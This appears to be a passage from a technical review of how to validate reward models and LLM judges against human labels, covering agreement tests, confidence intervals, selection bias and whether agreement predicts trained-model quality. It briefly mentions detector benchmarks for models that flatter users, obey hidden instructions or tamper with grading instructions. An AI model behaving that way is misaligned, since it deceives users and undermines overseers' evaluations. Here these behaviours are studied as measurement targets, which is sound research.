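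Calderon and colleagues propose choosing between LLMs by averaging $\rho_f$ over all held-out people. They prove that the best possible judge under this measure gives the majority label, or the mean when labels are numbers. This fits the argument about ceilings, since a perfect predictor of the average beats every individual. The measure can still mislead when most items get similar labels. On SummEval, a dataset of rated summaries, Mistral 7B averaged higher than GPT-4o (0.62 against 0.48), although it correlated much less with human ratings (0.12 against 0.54). Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the uneven distribution of ratings. A judge can be close to people's ratings on most items by giving the most common rating, but be almost useless for telling good answers from bad ones, which training requires.

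### When each person labels only a few items

The alternative annotator test compares the LLM with one person at a time. The data therefore have to record who gave each label, and each person has to label enough items for a separate comparison, though not necessarily all of them. Preference data often fall short, because large pools of raters each judge only a few pairs and many datasets leave out the raters' identities. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, adapt the test to such data. Instead of following individual people, they compare panels of labels:

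1. Draw a random sample of items, with repetition, as large as the original set.
2. For each item, draw three of its human labels to form a human panel.
3. Replace one of the three, at random, with the LLM's label to form a mixed panel.
4. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for the human panels ($R_h$) and the mixed panels ($R_m$).
5. Repeat many times (300 in the main experiments).

The hypotheses are

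$$H_0:\ R_m+\varepsilon\le R_h\qquad\qquad H_1:\ R_m+\varepsilon>R_h\qquad\qquad \varepsilon=0.1\,(1-R_h)$$

The LLM passes if $R_m+\varepsilon-R_h$ is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions. The margin $\varepsilon$ allows disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, to grow by a tenth. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panels' alpha has to be reliably above 0.56.

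This permits a larger drop in the LLM's own agreement with people than the margin suggests. Three labels form three pairs, and replacing one label changes two of those pairs, so alpha falls by roughly two thirds of the difference between human–human and human–LLM agreement. At the edge of the margin, human–LLM agreement $A$ is therefore about

$$A\approx R_h-0.15\,(1-R_h)$$

This falls from 0.54 at a human alpha of 0.60 to 0.08 at 0.20, and reaches zero at 0.13, where random labels would be just inside the margin. Omar and colleagues found a similar result in a simulation, where a random labeller began to pass once human alpha dropped below 0.1. They advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2.

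That advice rules out many of the cases that interest developers of reward models. In most of the researchers' datasets of preferences between generated outputs, alpha among the human raters was below 0.2, and for preferences between synthetic voices it was 0.01. An LLM that passes on such data can replace a human rater without loss only because the human labels have so little in common.

When people agree, the evidence for the test is fairly good. In simulations with a known right answer for each of 200 items, it passed 98% of the labellers that were more accurate than people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it still passed 88% of the more accurate ones. Among the real datasets, CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, has independent correct labels to check the results against. There, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that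 were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This result may not carry over to judging a chatbot's answers, which is a much less clear task than naming the object in a photograph.

Across 20 datasets, LLMs passed the test in 71 of 201 pairings of LLM and dataset (35%) when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Omar and colleagues also report a pass rate of 47% when each LLM uses its best prompt for each dataset. The second figure overstates how many LLMs are suitable, because trying up to five prompts on the same items gives an unsuitable LLM several chances to pass by luck. Developers who try several prompts can avoid this by choosing one on some of the items and running the test on the rest.

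A pass for the whole pool of raters can also hide failures within groups. On DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings for conversations, four LLMs passed with at least one prompt. When the researchers ran the test separately within 13 groups by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Each group has fewer labels than the full pool, so some of the failures could be due to a lack of data.

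Developers can apply both tests to a reward model if they convert its scores into labels, for example by recording which of two answers scores higher. The conversion discards the size of the score differences, so passing does not show whether those differences are right. The procedure in Omar and colleagues replaces one label in three, so it supports using the model alongside two people more directly than using the model alone.

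### When the corrections fail

Every formula in this section treats the difference between a rating and the true score as random error. A mistake that all raters share raises human–human agreement, and averaging more ratings doesn't remove it. The calculated ceiling then rises even though the labels are no more accurate. Uto says the real ceiling may be lower than the calculated one when raters share biases.

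The problem is worse if the reward model shares the raters' mistake. Suppose that on 10% of pairs, every rater prefers an answer that is confidently wrong. On the other 90%, each rater is right with probability 0.85, as before. Two raters now agree on 77% of pairs, and the formula gives a ceiling of 87%. Suppose also that two reward models are each right on 80% of the ordinary pairs, but one has learned the raters' mistake and always prefers the confidently wrong answer, while the other never does.

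| | Fooled as raters are | Never fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy | 74% | 64% |
| Accuracy after correction | 82% | 69% |
| True accuracy | 72% | 82% |

The correction makes the first model look better than it is and the second look worse, which widens the gap between them in the wrong direction. Both replacement tests have the same weakness because each defines a good label by its agreement with other raters. Omar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their test.

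Repeating the measurement does not help either if the model's errors are systematic, because a model can give the same answer almost every time without being any more likely to be right. Elangovan and colleagues compared Sonnet's 20 labels for each MNLI item with one another. Even on the items that people disagreed about most, alpha was 0.93 among Sonnet's labels, compared with 0.04 among the human labels.

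Developers can detect mistakes particular to one pool of raters by having a second pool, such as experts, label some of the same answers. If both pools are measuring the same thing and their ratings differ only by chance, the correlation between a single rating from each pool should equal the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With a reliability of 0.40 for crowdworkers and 0.60 for experts, that is 0.49. If the observed correlation is 0.30, dividing it by 0.49 gives an estimated correlation of 0.61 between what the two pools are measuring. One pool's ratings then reflect something that the other's do not, and the developers have to decide which pool the reward model should follow.

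This check misses mistakes that both pools make. To find those, developers need evidence from outside the ratings, such as a check of the web links in the answers that Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers preferred.

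## Working with few labels

Human labels cost money, so many checks of reward models use a few hundred labels or fewer. With so few, chance alone can change an agreement statistic by more than the difference in agreement between two reward models.

### How uncertain a typical figure is

For a correlation, developers can compute a margin of error with Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale so that the error is about the same size at every level. For a correlation $r$ from $n$ items, the 95% interval on the stretched scale is

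$$z\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\qquad\text{with}\qquad z=\frac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

A correlation of 0.50 gives a $z$ of 0.549. With 50 items the margin is 0.286, so the interval for $z$ runs from 0.263 to 0.835, which converts back to correlations of 0.26 to 0.68. For pairwise accuracy $a$, the margin is $1.96\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$.

| Items or pairs | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.50 | Margin for an accuracy of 70% |
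|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 | ±13 points |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | ±9 points |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | 0.45 to 0.55 | ±3 points |

Halving the margin takes about four times as many labels. Fisher's formula is for Pearson's correlation, and intervals for Spearman's rho are slightly wider.

### Several answers to one prompt

Both formulas assume that every item is independent of the others. Answers to the same prompt are not. If a prompt asks for a proof and the reward model cannot follow proofs, it may get every pair from that prompt wrong. With $k$ pairs per prompt and a correlation of $\phi$ between being right on one pair and on another from the same prompt, the variance of the measured accuracy grows by a factor of

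$$1+(k-1)\phi$$

Suppose developers test 1,000 pairs, ten from each of 100 prompts, and $\phi$ is 0.2. The factor is 2.8, so the 1,000 pairs give about as much information as 360 independent ones. The margin for an accuracy of 70% is then 4.8 points, compared with 2.8 points if all 1,000 pairs were independent.

Nobody needs to know $\phi$ to get the margin right, because a bootstrap over prompts takes it into account:

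1. Draw prompts at random, with repetition, until there are as many as in the original test.
2. Take all the answers to each drawn prompt together, with their labels.
3. Compute the agreement statistic on this new sample.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing single answers instead of whole prompts would treat the answers as independent and make the interval too narrow.

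The number of prompts can matter more than the number of labels. *CogEvol* (2026), a report from the company CogEvol and Tsinghua University, describes models that turn a course brief into slides or interactive web pages. The developers compared their reward with human ratings of 128 pages. The part of the reward that comes from LLM judges looking at the page had a Spearman correlation of 0.741 with the human ratings. If the pages were independent, the interval would be about 0.65 to 0.81. But they came from only eight prompts, with eight pages per prompt from each of two models. If $\phi$ were 0.2, the 128 pages would carry about as much information as 32 independent ones, and the interval would be roughly 0.53 to 0.87. Even a bootstrap over prompts is unreliable with only eight prompts. Rating two pages from each of 64 prompts would have been a better use of the same effort.

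### Telling two reward models apart

Suppose reward model A is right on 70% of pairs and reward model B on 68%, and on 20% of pairs one of them is right and the other wrong. A alone is then right on 11% of pairs and B alone on 9%. The remaining 80% tell developers nothing about which is better. If $d$ is the true difference in accuracy and $q$ the share of pairs on which only one model is right, the number of pairs needed is about

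$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(q-d^2)}{d^2}$$

Detecting a difference of 2 points takes (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1996/0.0004, or about 3,900 pairs. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. A difference of 5 points would need about 620 pairs.

With 1,000 pairs, the test would detect the 2-point difference only 29% of the time. The observed gap would have to be at least 2.8 points to be significant, so any significant result in A's favour would overstate A's lead.

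Testing both models on the same pairs keeps the number needed down to 3,900. With a separate sample for each model, developers would need about 8,400 pairs per model. The saving also applies to correlations. The robot-video reward model in *TrustRoboReward* reached a correlation of 0.55, against its predecessor's 0.49, on the same 1,000 instances. That gap is about 2.6 standard errors if the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, compared with about 1.8 if the models had been tested on separate samples.

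Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) found in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that when people rated two translation systems on different source texts instead of the same ones, the variance of the estimated difference between the systems rose by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

### Dividing a fixed budget of ratings

A developer who can pay for 600 ratings can have 600 answers rated once or 200 answers rated three times. Rating each answer more times makes its label more reliable, but rating more answers usually helps more. The table uses the earlier example, where a single rating has a reliability of 0.40 and the reward model's correlation with the true scores is about 0.67. The middle column gives the margin of error for that correlation after correcting for noise, assuming the reliability is known. The last column shows how well each design could estimate the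 reliability.

| Design | Margin for the corrected correlation | 95% interval for the reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 600 answers once | ±0.10 | Cannot be estimated |
| 300 answers once, 150 twice | ±0.11 | 0.26 to 0.53 |
| 200 answers three times | ±0.12 | 0.31 to 0.49 |

Rating every item once gives the most precise estimate, but only if the developer already knows from another source how reliable the ratings are. Otherwise, a correlation of 0.43 could come from a good reward model and noisy raters or from a mediocre model and careful raters. A mixed design, in which some items get a second rating, loses very little precision and can distinguish these cases, at least roughly. The second rating has to come from a different person if developers want to know how much people agree.

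When raters compare pairs of answers, it is also better to label more pairs once than fewer pairs several times. If each person picks the better answer 85% of the time and the reward model's true accuracy is 81%, labelling 600 pairs once gives a margin of error of about 5 points. Labelling 200 pairs three times and taking the majority gives a margin of about 7 points.

### One annotator and 50 items per question

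*Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (Zhuo and Liu, 2026) shows how little one can conclude from a small set of items, each rated once. Zhuo and Liu recorded 408 runs of an AI agent that explores software repositories and writes up what it has understood. LLM judges then answered five questions about the runs. To check the judges, one annotator labelled 250 items, 50 for each question. For the three questions about the agent's written conclusion, the researchers used Pearson's correlation to compare the judges' agreement with one another to their agreement with the annotator.

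| Question | Between judges | Between judges and annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Did the conclusion address the task? | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Did the recorded evidence support it? | 0.32 | −0.09 |
| Did the agent stop at the right time? | 0.46 | 0.24 |

In every case, the judges agreed more with one another than with the annotator. But with 50 items, the second figure in the right-hand column could be anywhere from −0.36 to 0.19, and the third anywhere from −0.04 to 0.49. Both ranges include zero, so it is unclear whether the judges track the annotator's view on these questions at all.

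On the question about evidence, the annotator's label and the judges' combined label were within one step on a four-step scale for 98% of items, but their correlation was −0.135. Restriction of range is a likely reason, since nearly all the labels probably fell on neighbouring steps.

The annotator may have been wrong as often as the judges. According to the labelling notes, the annotator spent about 67 minutes on some 150 items, or 27 seconds each, although checking whether the evidence supports a conclusion requires reading the whole run. Zhuo and Liu accept that the judges may agree because they share habits or because they cross-reference long records better than a hurried person can. A second annotator on the same 50 items would have helped. If the two people had agreed well with each other, the judges would more likely be at fault. The labels would have been too noisy to test the judges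 if the two people had agreed no better than the first annotator did with the judges.

### Choosing a judge prompt on the validation labels

When developers try several prompts for an LLM judge and keep the one that agrees best with human labels, luck inflates its agreement on those labels. Luck also inflated the higher pass rate that Omar and colleagues report.

Suppose developers test 20 prompts on 100 items, and each prompt's scores have a true correlation of 0.50 with human ratings. Each measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.075. If the prompts' chance errors have a correlation of 0.7 because they share the same items and labels, the best of the 20 will on average reach about 0.58. On 100 new items, that prompt would average 0.50. Choosing between reward-model checkpoints, scoring scales or ways of combining several judges causes the same bias.

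*CogEvol* may have used the same human ratings to choose its judge prompts and to test them. Under the old prompts, scores clustered near the top of the scale. One model's pages averaged 4.88 out of 5 for scientific correctness, and 91% got full marks. New prompts with a description for each grade lowered the average to 3.54 and the share of full marks to 3%. On the 128 pages rated by people, the correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings rose from 0.672 to 0.741. The developers write that they also used agreement with human ratings to choose among candidate prompts, but in describing the test they do not say whether those ratings came from the same 128 pages. If they did, part of the rise may come from choosing prompts that happened to fit those ratings.

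*CogEvol* gives no confidence intervals, so the improvement could also be due to chance. If the old and new scores correlate at 0.85, the improvement is about 2.1 standard errors for 128 independent pages, but only about 1 if the pages carry as much information as 32 independent ones. The change in the spread of scores is better established, because it comes from 500 pages per model and needs no human ratings.

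Choosing on separate labels avoids this bias. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used such a split to measure the bias on 44 existing benchmarks. The researchers tested Jev, a commercial model that answers fixed questions with probabilities instead of text, as a detector of failures such as flattering the user or obeying a hidden instruction. For each benchmark they tried 15 to 40 strategies, which combined differently worded questions with rules for turning the answers into a score. They chose the best strategy on half the items, scored it on the other half, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. Items built from the same source stayed in the same half.

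The study measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen item with a failure scores higher than a randomly chosen item without one. Chance gives 0.5. Questions written for a particular benchmark beat a generic question by a median of 0.006, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.015. Picking the best of those questions on the same items used for scoring would have overstated their performance by 0.008, which is more than the median gain.

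The bias depended heavily on the number of items. When all strategies were candidates, it reached 0.13 on two benchmarks with 43 and 44 items. On 16 larger and better-balanced benchmarks, the median bias was 0.008 and the maximum was 0.027. These figures come from half-sized samples, so choosing on all the items would have caused a somewhat smaller bias. Most of the labels came from rules or LLM judges, but the arithmetic of selection is the same for human labels.

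Splitting 200 labels in half leaves only 100 for the final figure. Developers can recover some precision by repeating the split, as Guo and colleagues did, provided they choose the prompt again in each split. The average across splits then describes the procedure for choosing a prompt, and the prompt they finally adopt may do slightly better or worse.

Setting a single threshold takes fewer labels than choosing among dozens of strategies. Ten labels can correct a threshold that is far off, but they can also worsen one that was already good. Fitting Jev's threshold on ten labelled items raised its median F1, a measure that combines the share of failures found with the share of flags that are correct, from 0.706 to 0.793. On the benchmarks whose labels the researchers considered validated, however, it lowered F1 by 0.025.

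### Adding automatic scores to human labels

Prediction-powered evaluation uses automatic scores to make an estimate based on human labels more precise. Gao and colleagues use it to estimate how much better people would rate one translation system than another.

People rate both systems' outputs on $L$ source texts, and an automatic metric scores both on the same texts and on $U$ more. For text $j$, let $h_j$ be the difference between the two systems' human scores and $m_j$ the difference between their automatic scores. The estimate is

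$$\hat\delta=\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}m_j+\frac1L\sum_{\text{labelled}}\left(h_j-\lambda m_j\right)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the metric gives system A an average lead of 0.50 points on the unlabelled texts. On the labelled texts, the metric gives A a lead of 0.70, but human ratings give it a lead of only 0.40. The metric overstates A's lead there by 0.30, so the method subtracts 0.30 from 0.50 and estimates a lead of 0.20. The corrected estimate is right on average for any fixed $\lambda$, however biased the metric is, as long as the labelled texts are drawn at random from the same pool as the unlabelled ones.

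The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the automatic scores count, and at 0 only the human scores remain. With the best weight, the variance is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(h)}{L}\left(1-\frac{U}{L+U}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $h_j$ and $m_j$ across texts. With 100 human-labelled texts, 800 others and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the bracket is 0.78. The 100 labels are then worth about 129. A $\rho$ of 0.7 would make them worth 177, and a $\rho$ of 0.3 only 109. No quantity of automatic scores can save more than a share $\rho^2$ of the human labels, so a mediocre metric saves little even when it costs nothing to run.

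Gao and colleagues tested the method on six translation datasets from 2022 to 2024 in which every output already had a human score. They gave the method human scores for 20 to 200 texts and automatic scores for 800 more, then compared its estimates with the difference over the full dataset. They repeated this 1,000 times. When they used only scores from GEMBA, an LLM-based metric, the supposed 95% intervals were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Intervals based on both human and automatic scores contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone.

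Very small samples are still a problem. The best weight has to come from the same few labels as the estimate, and in simulations the standard test could produce too many false positives. A permutation test, which randomly swaps the two systems' labels many times to measure how large a difference can arise by chance, was more reliable but less likely to detect real differences.

An older method, from *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues, 2023), uses human labels to estimate how often a metric mistakes a win for a draw or a loss, and then corrects the metric's results on unlabelled texts. Metrics alone gave the same outcome as a human evaluation in only about half of the comparisons between systems. With the correction, the researchers matched the full human evaluation in 95% of cases, using about half the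 usual number of human labels. But unlike prediction-powered evaluation, this method assumes that error rates are the same on easy and hard inputs, although metrics make more mistakes on answers of similar quality.

Gao and colleagues estimate differences between systems, but the general formula also works for a reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it agrees with people, although they did not test that use. Let $h_j$ be 1 if the reward model picks the same answer as a person and 0 if not, and define $m_j$ the same way with an LLM judge in place of the person. Suppose the reward model matches the judge on 78% of 5,000 pairs without human labels. On 200 pairs with both kinds of label, it matches the judge on 80% and people on 70%. With $\lambda$ at 1, its estimated accuracy is 78 + 70 − 80, or 68%. If the judge and the reward model share mistakes, the human labels still correct for them,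 but using the judge may not greatly reduce the number of human labels needed.

### Rare failures

Suppose one answer in 500 contains a serious failure, such as a dangerous medical dose. A random sample of 200 answers has a 67% chance of containing no such failure, and developers would need to sample about 1,500 answers for a 95% chance of including at least one. If a reward model scored all the failing answers highly, this would barely lower any agreement statistic, yet training could make the failure common because it favors high-scoring answers.

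If none of $n$ answers fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, or 1.5% for 200 answers. In the CogEvol report, people tried out pages from an early build and from the final model. Two of the early build's 24 pages did not open properly, while all 30 of the final model's pages did. The final model's true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, and if it were 8%, the rate seen in the early build, all 30 pages would open properly about 7% of the time. The report rightly calls these results directional.

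A random sample may also contain no examples of the behaviour a detector is meant to find. In one benchmark that Guo and colleagues used, a model could have tampered with the instructions for grading its work but did so in none of 50 cases, so those cases cannot show whether Jev would recognise tampering. The researchers excluded this benchmark and five others that had fewer than five items in the rarer class.

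Targeted sampling selects examples that are more likely to be failures. Developers can use keyword searches or an automatic test to find them, or pick examples on which a second scorer disagrees with the reward model. For CogEvol, the developers ran 119,122 existing pages in a browser, more than any team of raters could have tried, and found that about 22% of the pages that completed the test crashed or did not respond to their controls.

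Suppose a detector flags 500 of 10,000 answers, and people label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones. They find 20 serious failures among the flagged answers and none among the others. Developers can then test the reward model on these 20 failures, whereas a random sample of 200 answers would have contained about two. If the reward model scores 15 of the 20 above an acceptable answer to the same prompt, it is wrong on 75% of them, with an interval from about 53% to 89%. This estimate is imprecise but enough to show a serious fault.

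The targeted sample cannot serve as an ordinary test set. Half of the labelled answers came from the flagged group, which makes up only 5% of the pool. The raw failure rate of 10% therefore has to be reweighted:

$$0.05\times0.20+0.95\times0=0.01$$

The estimate is 1%, but the 100 unflagged answers are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3% among the answers the detector passed. Failures the detector cannot recognise may therefore outnumber the ones it found, so part of the budget should still go to a random sample.

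Disagreements can also point to faults in the labels. Guo and colleagues examined cases in which Jev confidently contradicted a benchmark's label. In one sycophancy benchmark, they found that the label recorded whether the model's answer was wrong, not whether the model had given in to the user. However, correcting only disputed labels biases the measured accuracy, which can only rise because changing a disputed yes-or-no label always turns a disagreement into an agreement. Guo and colleagues kept the original labels in their main results and reported the corrected ones separately. Developers who want to use corrected labels should also recheck a random sample of the items where the reward model and the label agree.

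## Testing whether agreement predicts the trained model

Developers can test whether a reward model's agreement with people predicts the quality of a system trained on its scores. They measure several reward models' agreement with the same human labels, train a copy of the same system with each, and check whether the reward models with higher agreement produce better systems. Each reward model is one data point, so a test of nine reward models has a sample size of nine, even if each agreement score is based on thousands of labels.

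### Selection and training as outcomes

The easier outcome to measure is the quality of the answers a reward model picks in best-of-n selection, where it chooses one of n answers to each prompt. Suppose a chatbot answers a hard question correctly 40% of the time. At least one of four answers is correct in 87% of cases, so perfect selection would be correct 87% of the time and random selection 40%. A reward model whose picks are correct 60% of the time achieves (60 − 40)/(87 − 40), or 43%, of the possible improvement. Developers can generate the answers once and reuse them for every reward model, so differences between training runs don't affect the comparison.

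The other outcome is the quality of the system after training. In reinforcement learning, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the system's answers change as it learns, and the reward model has to score answers that the original system would hardly ever have written. Selection can't go that far. The penalty that Stiennon and colleagues used grows with the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become, and for best-of-n selection the average of that logarithm is

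$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing the answer the reward model scores highest keeps the output distribution close to the original model's, with a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats when choosing from 16 answers and 2.5 when choosing from 32. Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty, or none, can move the model much further. The result also depends on the algorithm, the settings and chance, so two trained models may differ for reasons unrelated to their reward models.

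### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes both to measure agreement and to judge the trained systems. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 chatbots, with the preferences of 6,120 Chatbot Arena users. They excluded ties when computing pairwise accuracy. They also ranked the 20 chatbots by each reward model's scores and correlated that ranking with the human one.

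They then chose nine popular reward models that did well on the older benchmark RewardBench, and used each to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model from Meta:

1. The chatbot wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. The reward model scored all the answers. The best-scoring answer became the "chosen" one, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the "rejected" one. The drawn ranks were the same for every reward model.
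3. The researchers trained the chatbot on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

For six days in September 2024, users of Chatbot Arena compared the nine trained chatbots and three untrained ones without knowing which was which. A Bradley–Terry model converted their 12,190 votes into a score for each chatbot.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Spearman over 20 chatbots | Score of the trained chatbot |
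|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

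Of the measures based on human preferences, pairwise accuracy best predicted the trained chatbots' scores. In the table, those scores have a correlation of 0.71 with accuracy and −0.05 with the Spearman column. Athene-RM-70B did well on both measures, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93 and an accuracy of 67%. But Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which ranked the 20 chatbots best, had the lowest accuracy, and the chatbot trained with it was among the worst. Ranking whole chatbots averages out errors on single answers, but those errors still affect training. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a web summary of the study, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and Spearman's correlation to choose one for ranking chatbots.

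Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178 before it was trained with any of the reward models. Four of the nine reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, produced a chatbot that users liked no better than this original. Among the nine, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results.

The benchmark also includes a scorer called NaiveVerbosityModel, which evidently scores the longer answer higher. Its accuracy was 59.8%, higher than that of three of the nine reward models, but it was right on only 6% of the pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. An accuracy of about 60% on these votes is therefore weak evidence that a reward model measures anything beyond length.

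### How far nine points can go

Frick and colleagues conclude that their evaluations reach a correlation of 0.77 with the outcome, but they don't say which measure or prompts produced that figure. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95 for the 0.77, and from about 0.1 to 0.93 for the 0.71 in the table. Accuracy probably has some positive relation to the outcome, but nine models are too few to show whether it is strong enough to use for choosing a reward model.

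The headline figure is even less certain because it was selected from many correlations. The researchers compared seven measures on seven kinds of prompt, which gives 49 correlations for the human preferences alone. With nine data points, the correlation between two unrelated quantities is above 0.67 or below -0.67 5% of the time. Accuracy on coding prompts, for instance, has a correlation of 0.79, but nobody had picked out coding prompts beforehand. The same caution applies to a more interesting finding, that a reward model's score on its weaker kinds of prompt predicted the outcome better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The researchers' explanation is plausible, since a system in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak, but the increase from 0.71 to 0.80 is far too small to confirm it.

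The result also depends heavily on the two Athene reward models. Without them, the correlation between accuracy and the outcome falls from 0.71 to 0.28. Four of the researchers had also worked on Athene. The votes were blind, so their involvement is no reason to doubt the scores, but it does mean the main finding needs to be repeated with other reward models at the top.

More votes would hardly help. Each chatbot's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and noise of that size accounts for only about 8% of the variance between the nine scores. The differences between the scores are modest. On the usual Arena scale, the largest gap in the table, 44 points, means that users would prefer the better chatbot about 56% of the time. The test needs more reward models, as well as repeated training runs with the same reward model to show how much a score changes by chance.

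Two features of the design probably raised the correlation. First, the test preferences, the final votes and most of the training prompts came from the same website. Second, in DPO as used here, the reward model scores only answers from the original chatbot, so the experiment would not have exposed a reward model that fails on the unfamiliar answers that appear later in reinforcement learning. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may place different demands on a reward model.

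Another part of the benchmark tests whether reward models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, using 2,555 prompts whose answers can be checked. The prompts come from existing tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following, and each has 32 answers from one chatbot. Average accuracy on this task has a correlation of about 0.60 with the Arena scores. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for the style of the answers, the correlations for the human-preference measures fell slightly, while those for the correctness measures stayed the same. On the coding prompts, many reward models picked worse answers as n grew, because a larger set of answers is more likely to include a wrong one that the reward model overrates. Developers should therefore try several values of n.

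### A synthetic test of the same question

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* avoids the cost of human votes by using a reward model in place of human raters. The researchers trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preferences, but swapped a different share of the labels for each. They treated one reward model as the true standard, measured the others' accuracy against it, and trained a chatbot with each. They repeated this with every reward model as the standard, which gave 90 combinations.

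For each combination they computed the share of the possible improvement that a reward model achieved:

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average score under the standard, $\pi_0$ is the original chatbot, $\pi$ is the chatbot trained with the imperfect reward model, and $\pi^*$ is the one trained with the standard itself. If the three chatbots average 1.0, 2.2 and 3.0, training with the imperfect reward model produced a gain of 1.2 out of a possible 2.0, or 60%.

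Accuracy on RewardBench's pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO. The researchers describe the relation as weak, though correlations of this size are not weak by usual standards. Still, the relation is too loose for picking the reward model that will produce the best chatbot. The researchers recorded where the most accurate reward model's chatbot ranked among the trained ones, divided one by that rank, and averaged the results. The average was 0.52 for PPO, about the same as if the most accurate reward model had always produced the second-best chatbot.

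They then varied the way of measuring agreement. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each measure with the outcome.

| Measure of agreement | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench's own pairs | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy on pairs written by the chatbot in training | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on two of five answers per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy on all five answers | 0.66 | 0.67 |
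| Calibration error on all five answers | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The second row is relevant to the advice to test reward models on on-policy answers. For PPO, on-policy answers gave the highest correlation of the five sources tried, but their 0.65 is within the error of about 0.05 of the 0.61 for RewardBench's pairs. They did worse for best-of-n selection. The case for on-policy answers therefore rests more on measuring accuracy on the kind of answers the reward model will score than on any proven gain in predicting which reward model will produce the best trained model.

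The choice of answers in each pair made a larger difference. The researchers sorted the answers to each prompt by quality. The most predictive pairs for PPO compared a very good answer with a middling one, while those for best-of-n selection compared a middling answer with a poor one. The PPO result is consistent with the way PPO pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers.

The choice of test prompts also affected how well accuracy predicted results. For best-of-n selection, accuracy on mathematics predicted results on mathematics (correlation 0.61) much better than accuracy on any other kind of prompt did. For PPO, that correlation was only 0.15, possibly because training on one kind of prompt affects the answers to others. Replacing the test prompts with new ones also weakened the correlation for PPO. Adding more answers per prompt helped less when the number of human comparisons was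 held constant. It still improved the prediction for best-of-n selection but brought no significant advantage for PPO.

The design is seriously limited because all ten reward models share a starting model and differ only in how many of their labels were wrong. Real candidates also differ in size, training data and the kinds of response they score highly, and the standard they have to meet is not closely related to them. So 0.61 may well be too high for a choice between reward models from different developers.

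### When selection improves and training does not

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested many more reward models in *RewardBench 2*, though mainly against correctness. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. They used programs, LLM judges and manual checks to decide which answers were good. A high score therefore shows that a reward model ranks accurate, safe and relevant answers above worse ones, and is only indirect evidence that it agrees with people's preferences.

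For the first outcome, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven standard tests. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and their average results was 0.87. If the reward models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.82 to 0.91, but many share a base model and training data. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open chatbot model with no preference training yet. The researchers also tried stronger chatbots, but too many of the 16 answers were then correct for the choice to matter, so a best-of-n test needs prompts that the chatbot sometimes gets wrong.

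For the second outcome, the researchers trained Tulu 3 8B SFT by PPO with 17 reward models. Before this training, Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The researchers also ran the reward models on the human preferences in Preference Proxy Evaluations. The table gives the range within each group.

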